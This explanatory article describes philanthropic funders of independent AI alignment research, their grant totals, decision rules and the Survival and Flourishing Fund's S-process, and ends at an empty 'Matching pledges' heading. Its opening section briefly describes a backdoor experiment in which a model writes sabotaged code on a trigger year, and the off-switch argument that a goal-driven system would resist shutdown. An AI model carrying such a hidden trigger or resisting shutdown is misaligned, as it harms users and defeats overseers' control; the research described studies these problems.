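# Small-grant funders of independent and conceptual AI alignment research

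## The funders, the researchers and the sums involved

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Most people who work on it draw a salary from an AI company, a university or a research institute. Others rely on successive grants, and since 2017 a few small philanthropic programmes have specialised in funding them. The two with the longest records are the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The LTFF made small grants from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026. The SFF has organised larger grants since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor.

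### Conceptual research and independent researchers

Much alignment research consists of experiments on models. For example, a researcher might train a language model to write sound code when the prompt gives one year and sabotaged code when it gives the next, put the model through ordinary safety training, and count how often it still writes sabotaged code. Such a test produces a numerical result, and another team can repeat it.

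Conceptual research works mainly by argument, definition and proof. A standard example is the off switch. If a system always picks the action with the highest expected score on some goal, and being switched off would lower that score, then it has a reason to prevent it. This holds for almost any goal. Adding a bonus for being switched off can create the opposite problem, because a large enough bonus gives the system a reason to get itself switched off. Researchers try to define a goal that provably avoids both problems, or to prove that none exists. They usually call this mathematical part of the work "theory". It is cheap because it needs little equipment, but funders have no test score and must judge either the argument or the person making it.

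An independent researcher is funded by grants and not employed by a university, company or research institute. A typical grant covers a stipend for three to twelve months, and sometimes computing time or a desk in a shared office. When the grant ends, the researcher applies for another or finds a job.

Much American philanthropy passes through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the charity makes gifts on the donor's advice. US tax rules generally bar these accounts from paying individuals, but they can support an independent researcher through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for people or projects without charitable status. The sponsor usually takes on legal and financial responsibility for the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires independent researchers to have an agreement with a sponsor before they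 apply.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants shows this arrangement in a column naming the charity that receives the money. In 2025 the fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by David Lorell. Both sums went to Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong. The fund also recommended $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, a small theory group. That money went to Ashgro, which a commenter on *Announcing SparkWell* describes as a sponsor focused on AI safety. LTFF, by contrast, could pay individuals directly, so researchers without a sponsor could still apply.

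### The funders in order of founding

LTFF opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a grant-making programme of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Donors large and small funded it, and a handful of part-time managers, most of whom also worked in the field, decided on the grants. Its remit was the long-run future of humanity, and an earlier grant of $50,000 went to a Harvard postdoc for work on the psychology of effective altruism. In its last years the fund paid mostly for work on risks from AI, but its lifetime total also includes grants for work other than alignment research.

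According to the *May 2021* payout report (2021) from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the fund's managers spent $1.4 million in 2020 and made 27 grants worth $1.65 million between November 2020 and spring 2021, about $61,000 each. The fund's *April 2023* report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million, paid between January 2022 and April 2023. The average grant had fallen to about $37,000, but those sixteen months accounted for more than a third of all the money LTFF had ever given.

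SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had funded. Tallinn was a founding engineer at Skype. Liron Shapira, who was helping to decide SFF's 2026 grants at the time, writes in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that Tallinn led an early investment round in the AI company Anthropic and is now one of its largest shareholders. SFF's organisers, who call it a "virtual fund", collect applications and arrange the evaluation, and the donors then pay the charities. Besides Tallinn, donors have included the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, in 2020 and 2021, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in later rounds.

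Recommenders, who change from round to round, evaluate applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) records twelve of them for 2025. Under the S-process, each recommender states how much a further dollar to each applicant is worth, and an algorithm divides the money. SFF has always leaned towards organisations. According to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* page, it generally supported existing charities, while a sister programme under the same leadership made the smaller grants to individuals.

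Lightspeed Grants followed in June 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure ran it, Tallinn was again the main donor, and about five evaluators chose the grants. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) said the application would take an hour or two and invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million from a $5 million budget. Lightspeed exceeded that budget, organising $9.62 million of the total reported for the second half of 2023 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

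Three other programmes from these years are harder to put figures on. Manifund is a website where people post projects and ask for money. Part of its funding goes out by regranting, in which a donor gives a chosen person a budget to grant as they see fit. The projects on Manifund's *Oliver Habryka* page include the upkeep of LessWrong, a Brazilian Portuguese translation of an alignment course, and five teenagers' attempt to build a device that reads brain signals. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) funds almost only AI work and shares its leadership with LTFF, since Caleb Parikh has run both. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit with interests in several emerging technologies, makes small grants for AI safety. SFF's 2026 Main Round assigned the institute itself about $1.1 million, of which $293,000 depends on it raising outside money.

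Two newer programmes now do most of what LTFF did. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and was an LTFF manager for years, launched the first, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, writes that any donor who gives away more than $100,000 a year can join a round, read the applications, and either choose projects or defer to an evaluator (SFF's term is "recommender"). Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3 per cent. The evaluators confirmed for the first round included Parikh, Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment.

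Habryka expected the first round to give away $15–25 million. His tentative donor list had $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, about $5 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and about $2 million each from LTFF and the ARM Fund. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the first round's grants are decided. Lightcone's staff check whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship themselves, so independent researchers do not have to find a sponsor first.

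The other successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026, on the day LTFF's managers announced that they were closing their fund. Lowe Lundin heads the new fund full-time, whereas LTFF's managers were part-time, and Parikh advises it. LTFF's managers decided to oversee the distribution of up to three quarters of their remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to leave the rest as a seed grant for the new fund, which started with about $1 million. Its grants will typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000.

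Individuals can apply to the Transformative AI Fund, but its founders' case to donors is mostly about helping people start new organisations. They expect a great deal of money from the AI industry to reach philanthropy soon, and they think the field has too few organisations to spend it. Theorists who work alone and don't want to found an organisation fit this plan less well than they fitted LTFF's. How much this matters will depend on the grants the fund makes, and its first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026.

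Many of these programmes share funders and evaluators. LTFF received $2.8 million of Tallinn's money through SFF, in two grants in 2021 and one in 2023, equal to about 8 per cent of everything LTFF gave. SFF also recommended $530,000 for the ARM Fund in 2024. LTFF and the ARM Fund then both put money into Lightcone Commons, as did Tallinn. Habryka helped decide grants at LTFF, ran Lightspeed Grants and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. His organisation was also the largest recipient in SFF's 2026 Main Round, with about $3.7 million if it earns all its matching money. A researcher turned down by one programme may well meet some of the same judges at the next, and adding the programmes' totals together would count some money twice.

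### How much money

EA Funds puts LTFF's lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million, which comes to about $43,000 a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes no lifetime total, but the grants it lists for 2019 to 2025 add up to about $151 million. That sum excludes the Lightspeed money and includes $9.4 million of matching pledges from 2025, which recipients get only if they raise money elsewhere. Not all of it went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of that year's $34.3 million to AI and the rest to biosecurity, fertility, longevity and other causes.

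SFF's donors gave $1.8 million in the first round of 2020, $21 million in the first round of 2023 and $63.6 million in the 2026 Main Round. The organisers had estimated $14–28 million for the 2026 round. Its actual total was nearly twice what LTFF gave in nine years.

SFF grants also tend to be much larger than LTFF grants. SFF made 88 awards in its 2025 round. Counting matching pledges, the median was about $240,000, and 25 were above $500,000. The largest, at just over $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development. Sums like these pay for a staff and an office. The awards to Wentworth and Lorell are near the middle of the range, and each is five or six times the average LTFF grant.

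SFF is therefore small only compared with Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main donors are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts their giving at more than $4 billion so far, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025, although the largest share has gone to global health. In 2017, the year LTFF opened, they gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit. More recently, Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), which is more than all of LTFF's grants combined.

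The gap between large and small funders has started to close from the large funders' side, though. Moskovitz, who had not appeared on SFF's list before, gave about $29 million of its 2026 Main Round and is the second-largest named donor to Lightcone Commons. The awards in his name include $1 million for Dovetail and $435,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, both small groups that work on theory.

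| Funder | Years | Total given | Typical grant | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | Just under $35 million | About $43,000 (average) | Part-time fund managers |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019– | About $151 million to 2025; $63.6 million in the 2026 Main Round | About $240,000 (median, 2025) | Recommenders, who change each round, and the donors |
| Lightspeed Grants | 2023 | $9.6 million | Requests of $5,000 to $5 million | About five evaluators |
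| Lightcone Commons | 2026– | $15–25 million expected in the first round | No set size | Donors, who may defer to evaluators |
| Transformative AI Fund | 2026– | About $1 million to start with | Below $150,000 | Full-time staff |

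## How the Long-Term Future Fund judged applications

Until mid-2021 LTFF ran three application rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. The payout report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) then announced that people could apply at any time. Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in February 2021, credits the change with bringing in projects that funders with fixed deadlines or narrower interests never saw. The change also created much more work. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) reports 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. The managers who read them generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund.

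### From form to payment

A manager could reject an application without a full evaluation, which the fund called a desk rejection. Otherwise, the application went to a lead manager, whom the fund called the "principal investigator". According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), the lead manager weighed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, then scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The application passed if its average score exceeded a threshold.

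In 2019, when there were far fewer applications, the managers voted independently and held discussions until they agreed, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) records. By 2023, Bergal writes, a single manager looked at most applications, so there were often few votes to average. When there was a second reviewer, it was often Bergal. She describes the fund as having gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

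Averaging scores can sink a grant that one manager strongly supports, which is a problem for a fund that hopes for rare big successes. Suppose the threshold is 2.9. A grant that gets a 3 from each of three managers is approved, but a grant that gets one 5 and two 1s is rejected because its average is only 2.3. However, in the payout report that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues published in 2024, main author Linchuan Zhang writes that the fund's policy leaned toward funding a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. This is hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal.

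Zhang's example is a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for AI safety. The lead manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar. It went to a vote and passed. Only the lead manager had to score a grant, so lukewarm colleagues may have left other grants unscored.

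Before scoring, the lead manager could ask for references, interview the applicant or send the proposal to a specialist. The amount of checking varied a lot. Bergal called Toby Bonvoisin, a doctoral student in pandemic modelling whom she didn't know, to find out whether he meant to stay in the field. She also sent Lee Sharkey's proposal for monitoring the internal processes of AI systems to several safety researchers. When a grantee wanted to stay anonymous, the managers sometimes asked an outsider to review the grant as a substitute for public scrutiny. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no tie to the fund, did this in 2020, and Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI did it in 2021.

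The fund raised the average score an application needed as money became scarcer. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and a large source of grants for this kind of work disappeared. The managers then raised it to 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the first increase would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants made earlier in 2022. In July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month, so the managers also put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that still met the threshold.

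In 2019, the managers' approvals were formally recommendations to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which made legal checks that each grant fitted its charitable objectives before paying it. *Our grantmaking process* describes a similar sequence at the ARM Fund, LTFF's sister fund. The ARM Fund uses the same scale from −5 to +5, with a threshold "likely" between 2.5 and 3, and separate reviewers carry out due diligence once a grant has passed.

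When deciding how much to pay independent researchers, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, started from 30 per cent below industry pay. He thought self-employed people should then get 20 to 40 per cent more to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and other costs an employer would bear. He wanted to avoid losing good people to industry without attracting applicants who hoped for easy money and little supervision. After FTX collapsed, he was no longer sure the rule was right, because lower stipends would have let more projects continue.

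### How many passed, and how quickly

From January 2022 to April 2023, LTFF paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Bergal and colleagues report that it accepted 37.4 per cent of applications in that period, or 50.0 per cent excluding desk rejections, which implies that managers desk-rejected about one application in four. The median response time was 29 days. Bergal put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days, though she called that figure "very unstable". A few applicants had waited a very long time. Complaints about the wait are covered later, with the first-hand reports.

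The fund had been much harder to get into in 2020, when it made 34 grants from 211 applications (16 per cent). In the year to March 2023 it received four times as many applications but funded a larger share, making 263 grants from 878 applications (30 per cent). That share is lower than the 37.4 per cent for a largely overlapping period, probably because some of the 878 applicants had withdrawn or were still waiting. Money was relatively plentiful for most of the 12 months to March 2023, and the threshold was still 2.0 until November.

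There is less to compare for May 2023 to March 2024, because Zhang and colleagues open their report on that period without an acceptance rate or a response time. They write that the funding bar peaked around September 2023 and had since returned to about its early-2023 level of 2.5. The high bar presumably reduced acceptances for part of the period, although the managers also thought that applications had improved. Zhang had by then joined EA Funds full-time. The managers had also become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. They did so because other funders and employers now supported this popular subject, and they hoped to encourage work on other research agendas.

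### What the managers used instead of estimates

One manager guessed that the fund's managers made an explicit cost-effectiveness estimate for 5 to 20 per cent of grants. The fund's May 2021 report shows what such an estimate could look like, in Adam Gleave's reasoning about top-up grants for doctoral students. He supposed that an extra $20,000 a year would give a student between two and eight more productive hours a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time but leaned against paying $200. The amount he would pay could be four times higher or lower depending on the person, so his assessment of the person mattered more than the arithmetic.

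For the remaining grants, the managers described two substitutes. One was to estimate the value of a whole class of grants, such as stipends for independent researchers, and apply rough rules to each case. The other was to keep in mind a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making, and compare applications with it. If an application cost three times as much as the breakeven grant, the manager asked whether three breakeven grants would do more good.

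The scores were also rough. Managers mostly tried to decide whether a grant would clear the threshold, and they didn't carefully score grants that were obviously above or below it. The difference between a 4 and a 5 therefore meant much less than the difference between a 2 and a 3.

### Arguing for work that nobody could test

LTFF's published rationales show how it judged theoretical work, but they aren't a fair sample of its decisions. Managers showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it, so they may have left out their harshest doubts. From 2021, grantees could refuse a public report, and 52 of the 327 grantees in the sixteen months to April 2023 did. Bergal also stopped requiring managers to write detailed reports, because evaluating applications already overwhelmed them.

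Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 in November 2020 to work on a mathematical theory of alignment based on learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can infer from data. Habryka, who wrote the rationale in the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) payout report, was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round. But he admitted that he had never fully understood her research agenda.

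He did know Kosoy's other work. She had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the AI Alignment Forum, and he thought her reviews of other people's articles were excellent. He had also benefited from her earlier, narrower research on quantilization, where a system picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the top-scoring one, and on inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour.

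He relied on references to judge the agenda itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on alignment theory, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were strongly positive about it, as were a few independent researchers. Almost all of them thought it worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising direction in the field.

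LTFF later gave Kosoy a second $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. Habryka had still engaged relatively little with her central agenda, and he wrote that he hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him reasonably simply. He guessed that the work would mainly expose confusions in how people expect machine intelligence to behave, but said he didn't particularly trust this guess.

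LTFF twice funded theory largely on other people's judgment, and some of those people worked at the institute that later shared the cost. This can be sensible, because a funder who insists on following the mathematics personally will never support work that very few people can follow. But then the grant depends on the researcher's standing among those few people, and the fund adds no check of its own. The section on the funded theory covers what Kosoy's programme produced.

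Gleave's case for Adam Shimi, who got $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent research, is more cautious and more detailed. Shimi had just finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and wanted to move into alignment. He planned to find a formal definition of goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted. He liked the project anyway, because vague language causes a lot of misunderstanding in AI safety, and even failed attempts at a definition can reveal hidden assumptions.

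Gleave could judge one piece of Shimi's past work, a literature review on goal-directedness. He thought it was an excellent introduction, but the rest worried him. Shimi had a short record in alignment, and Shimi's papers on distributed computing had six citations between them. Gleave didn't know that field well enough to assess the papers himself, but he counted it as a good sign that one had appeared at a top conference.

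Gleave also set a high bar for long-term independent research, since he thought few people do good research in isolation. It helped Shimi's application that he had research experience from his doctorate, that he was looking for a job at an organisation but the pandemic had made that hard, and that Evan Hubinger of MIRI was mentoring him for about an hour a week. Hubinger, who was a guest manager at LTFF that round, stayed out of the vote and the final discussion.

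Habryka assessed AI Safety Camp, a programme where people try out alignment research together, in a 2019 write-up that the fund quoted again in 2021. He had a good impression of the organisers, though he didn't know any of them very well, and past participants had told him broadly good things. He supported the idea because Europe offered few chances to work on alignment. But he had almost no evidence of results, and wasn't sure he had seen any significant good come from earlier camps. He worried that conflict between participants, which reviews of past camps mentioned, could become serious, and that a mediocre camp might become Europe's main centre for alignment and cause lasting problems there. He recommended the grant because its cost was small compared with the possible benefit, but said he would want to engage more with the organisers before renewing it.

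He renewed the grant in the next round but called it the one he was most uncertain about, because he had received little evidence about the last two camps and hadn't looked closely at them. Participants in one camp had all produced a paper or some code, but as far as he could see, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it. He seems not to have applied the condition he had set a few months earlier.

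In all three cases the manager could say more about the people than about the idea, and used a colleague's or referee's opinion to fill the gap. Some managers argued that a good researcher should get money almost regardless of what they propose next. Hubinger made this case for John Wentworth, who received $35,000 in 2021 to test whether different minds tend to form the same abstractions. Hubinger liked the project, and four of the six managers gave it the maximum score. But he wrote that people who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so he would have backed Wentworth even if he hadn't liked the project.

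Habryka applied a similar principle to Alexander Turner, whose research included theorems on when AI systems would seek power. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's work, but considered Turner's grants among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had gained more insight than Habryka thought possible from an approach Habryka expected to fail, and Habryka wanted to reward people who showed him he was partly wrong. In 2023 the managers approved another $220,000 for Turner, a full year's stipend. Habryka's reasoning is a good argument for funding theory in particular, because a manager who funds only the theories he already believes will learn little from them.

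By mid-2021, LTFF had already funded Joe Collman twice. He studied debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot errors. Gleave credited Collman with finding a new problem in the method, but would normally have expected a clear record of finished projects by then. He approved a third grant, of $35,000, and wrote that he would put more weight on concrete output next time.

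### Just above and just below the threshold

The managers published their reasons only for grants they made. They illustrated rejections and near misses with fictionalised cases, most fully in August 2023. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and calculated the cost of funding everything above each score level. He and Zhang picked applications at random from each score band, and Zhang altered and combined them to create the fictionalised cases.

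| If the fund raised this much for six months | Score needed | An invented grant that it could then add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Well above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended PhD in theoretical computer science to look for new ways in which current models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new interpretability method ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
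| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, after an earlier grant with no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly impactful ($2,000) |

The threshold at the time, 2.9, fell within the $5 million band. Two of the invented applicants have doctorates in computer science and want to spend a year working independently, but they end up at opposite ends of the range. The weaker one wants to work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is to reason and pursue goals. That applicant also asked for more money and has already had one grant that led nowhere, while the stronger one has excellent references, so the gap doesn't show that the managers disliked the subject. Zhang and Parikh warned that the cases leave out much of what they knew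 about each applicant.

Zhang also described a kind of application that fell close to the bar, in which an above-average but not exceptional student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for a stipend of six to twelve months. A fairly prominent mentor is excited about the project, but LTFF's managers are not. Zhang scored the median case slightly below 2.5 and just above the old bar of 2.0. A longer track record or signs of unusual talent would raise the score, and rumours of dishonesty would lower it. So a mentor's enthusiasm was not enough to get a young applicant funded, although Kosoy had received a grant because of other researchers' enthusiasm.

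In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more invented cases, from $6,000 for weekend work on interpretability to $175,000 for three years of a doctorate. It described each as narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected but didn't say which, so they show only what borderline applications looked like. None of the nine is a project in mathematical theory. The closest is $65,000 for three people to build a benchmark for goal-directedness, the property Shimi had wanted to define, in language models. Nine altered examples can't show that the fund had lost interest in theory, and its grant records are better evidence.

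### Funding friends and colleagues

Managers and applicants often knew each other. In 2020, one manager drafted a conflict-of-interest policy, published as the Long-Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback*, which said that a significant fraction of grants would go to people with whom the managers had a past relationship. Under the draft, managers would withdraw from decisions about a current partner, a recent ex-partner or a close relative. They could take part in decisions about housemates, close friends and collaborators, but would disclose those ties to the public. Ordinary friendships required neither withdrawal nor disclosure.

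Several commenters thought this policy was far too lax. One said that a close friendship or an active collaboration should obviously disqualify a manager. Others feared that people "in the community" would have an unfair advantage, and that the policy would achieve nothing if conflicted managers still effectively made the decision. Another pointed out that LTFF's many small donors depended on public disclosure, whereas the few rich donors behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could ask for the details privately.

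The manager answered that usually only one or two people at the fund knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers had at most about an hour together for any grant. If the person who understood the project withdrew, the others would either drop the grant or vote for it on that person's word. In the second case, that person's judgment would still decide the grant, but less openly. The manager preferred to let the conflicted person vote, seek more outside references and tell donors about the connection.

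This is a reasonable defence of using what insiders know, but it doesn't address the worry about bias, and the fund later changed its rules. Under the internal policy that EA Funds released, a manager with a close friend, housemate or close colleague among the applicants would by default neither discuss nor vote on the grant. The manager could still provide information, as a referee would. If this left nobody able to evaluate an application, the fund would try to pass it to another good funder. If that failed, it might go ahead despite the conflict after careful discussion. One example in the policy is a technical AI safety application from a housemate of the only manager who knows the field. The new rules were stricter about voting, but managers no longer had to report conflicts or recusals publicly.

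Some managers reported conflicts of interest anyway. In the May 2021 report, Gleave and Habryka both withdrew from a decision on $5,280 for a podcast, and Gleave withdrew from another on a Berkeley research centre. But rules about friends and housemates don't cover subtler ties, such as working at the same organisation. Hubinger's outside support for Wentworth came from Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and he called MIRI researchers a good group for judging that sort of theory. Hubinger worked at MIRI himself, so the three opinions were not independent, though all three may have been right about Wentworth.

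A former manager criticised the fund more broadly in a comment on Bergal's *Reflections*. They had left for lack of time and decided not to return because they had grown sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". They proposed hiring full-time managers from a wider pool, even if the new managers knew less about the field. Bergal agreed that part-time management worked badly and planned to recruit, but the fund had long struggled to find managers who understood technical alignment, since such people generally preferred to do research.

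## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund and regranting programmes divide money

In the S-process used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), each recommender in effect controls part of the budget and can spend it on a project that every other recommender would turn down. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers instead averaged their scores, so a proposal that one manager loved and the others doubted could easily go unfunded.

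### From application to grant

Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) go first to "speculators", people chosen by Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers to make fast grants. Speculators approve grants year-round, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval. SFF guarantees a place in the full round only to applicants who receive a speculation grant no later than two weeks after the deadline. Recommenders can add applications that no speculator backed, but over 95 per cent of those they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, so speculators decide most of what recommenders evaluate.

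The speculation grant counts towards the final award. In 2025, speculators awarded $200,000 to John Wentworth's research, and the full round brought the total to $258,000. If the recommenders choose a smaller sum, the recipient still keeps the whole speculation grant. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $235,000 from speculators that year, although the full round recommended only $85,000.

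The recommenders then draw a marginal value function for each application, a curve that gives the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been a recommender four times, described three settings after his first round in 2021: how much the first dollar is worth, how much money the applicant could use, and how the curve bends in between. In the simplest case, the curve is a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *v* and extra money becomes useless at *c*, then the next dollar after the applicant has received *x* is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*c*). Recommenders could also value saving money for a later round, which the software treated as one more applicant called "hold". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary stage that filters applications.

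The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders then hold several meetings. They choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like, and can revise their curves until the last meeting ends. A recommender with a conflict of interest may answer questions about an applicant but can't fund it. This restriction does less damage than it did at LTFF because any other recommender can still fund the applicant. At LTFF, the conflicted manager was often the only one who understood the project.

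The funder also draws a second set of curves, one for each recommender. These show how much the funder values letting that person direct another dollar, so a recommender who argues well in the meetings may end up with a larger budget. In Mowshowitz's first round, the recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least, not counting what they chose to hold back.

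Finally, the software simulates the recommenders taking turns until their budgets run out. On each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most on that recommender's curves, counting what the others have already given. The funder can then adjust the results, as Tallinn could in 2025.

### A worked example

Suppose recommenders A and B have $60,000 each and there are two applicants, a theory project (T) and a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour (E). A values the first dollar to T at 10 and the first dollar to E at 4. B sees no value in funding T and values the first dollar to E at 8. These values fall in a straight line as an applicant receives more money, reaching 0 at $100,000 for T and $200,000 for E.

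A starts with T because A values the first dollar to T at 10 and the first dollar to E at 4. Once A has given T $60,000, A values the next dollar to T at 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. By then B has given E $60,000, so A values another dollar to E at only 2.8. A therefore never switches to E, and each applicant ends up with $60,000.

A committee that averaged the two curves would divide the money differently. It would value the first dollar to T at 5 and the first dollar to E at 6. It would give about the first $33,000 to E, until the value of E's next dollar had also fallen to 5, and then split the rest so that the next dollar to either was worth the same. The money would run out when that value reached 3.375, with $32,500 going to T and $87,500 to E. If both recommenders had to approve every grant, T would get nothing because B valued it at zero.

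| Rule | Theory project T | Evaluation group E |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders take turns | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Average the two curves | $32,500 | $87,500 |
| Both must approve | $0 | $120,000 |

Turn-taking also makes at least the crudest kind of exaggeration pointless. If A multiplied every value by ten, A's order of preference would stay the same, and so would the grants. Under plain averaging, doing this would double T's share to about $65,000. This matters because recommenders have no common unit. In Mowshowitz's round, the numbers worked mostly as a ranking. He thought the real differences between applicants were orders of magnitude, but he noticed that nobody used numbers that far apart.

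The way the funder divides money between recommenders has a large effect on how much each applicant gets. If the funder gave A $90,000 and B $30,000, T would get $70,000 and E $50,000. If the funder reversed the budgets, T would get $30,000 and E $90,000. A theorist who applies to SFF needs one recommender who likes the work and whom the funder trusts with a lot of money.

The weakness of the method is that the algorithm ignores B's objection. It makes no difference whether B thinks T is useless or dangerous, and B can only try to talk A out of funding it. The original 2021 rules let any recommender keep a grant off the public list, but not block it. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power because anyone who didn't use it would seem to endorse the grant. Mowshowitz suggested letting people enter negative values that everyone could see. An enthusiast is also more likely than a group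 to have overestimated a project.

### The 2025 round

SFF had twelve recommenders in 2025, six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Freedom Track recommenders look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and Shapira lists free speech, privacy and private property among the track's concerns. Fairness Track recommenders look for ways to use AI to give more power to people who have little. Applicants could flag their proposals for the Freedom or Fairness Track, but recommenders could fund anything that had a guaranteed place in the round.

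The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million, but its three recommenders directed $13.99 million, almost as much as the six in the Main Track. Most of this went to applications that were not flagged for freedom alone, since those that were received only $1.11 million from all tracks together. The labels are therefore a poor guide to what each group of recommenders wanted to fund.

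Besides the twelve people, a piece of software called the Synthetic Mean Recommender served as a thirteenth "recommender". It averages everyone's curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence, and takes its own turns with its own budget. In the worked example, if A, B and their synthetic mean each had $40,000, all of the synthetic mean's money would go to E, and the totals would be $40,000 for T and $80,000 for E. The software thus gives the group's combined judgment some influence in a process designed to avoid decisions by committee. It directed $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total.

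| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| ACS Research | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $0 | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 | None |
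| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 | $719,000 |

PIBBSS, which runs fellowships that bring researchers from other fields into AI safety, got 99 per cent of its award from the Freedom Track. ACS Research, a Prague group that studies how AI systems and people interact, got 98 per cent from the same track. If the Main Track's six recommenders had decided alone and given the same amounts, the two groups would have received $29,000 between them instead of $1.72 million. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got a similarly high share of its award from the Main Track. FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, got most of its money from the synthetic mean, which suggests that many recommenders liked it moderately.

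But these figures exaggerate the disagreement. In the worked example, A values E's first dollar at 4 but gives E nothing, because B is already paying and T looks better. Main Track recommenders may similarly have thought well of PIBBSS but left it to keener colleagues to fund. The table does show that a group could receive a million dollars without much help from half of the recommenders, which LTFF's system of average scores would have made difficult.

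### Matching pledges

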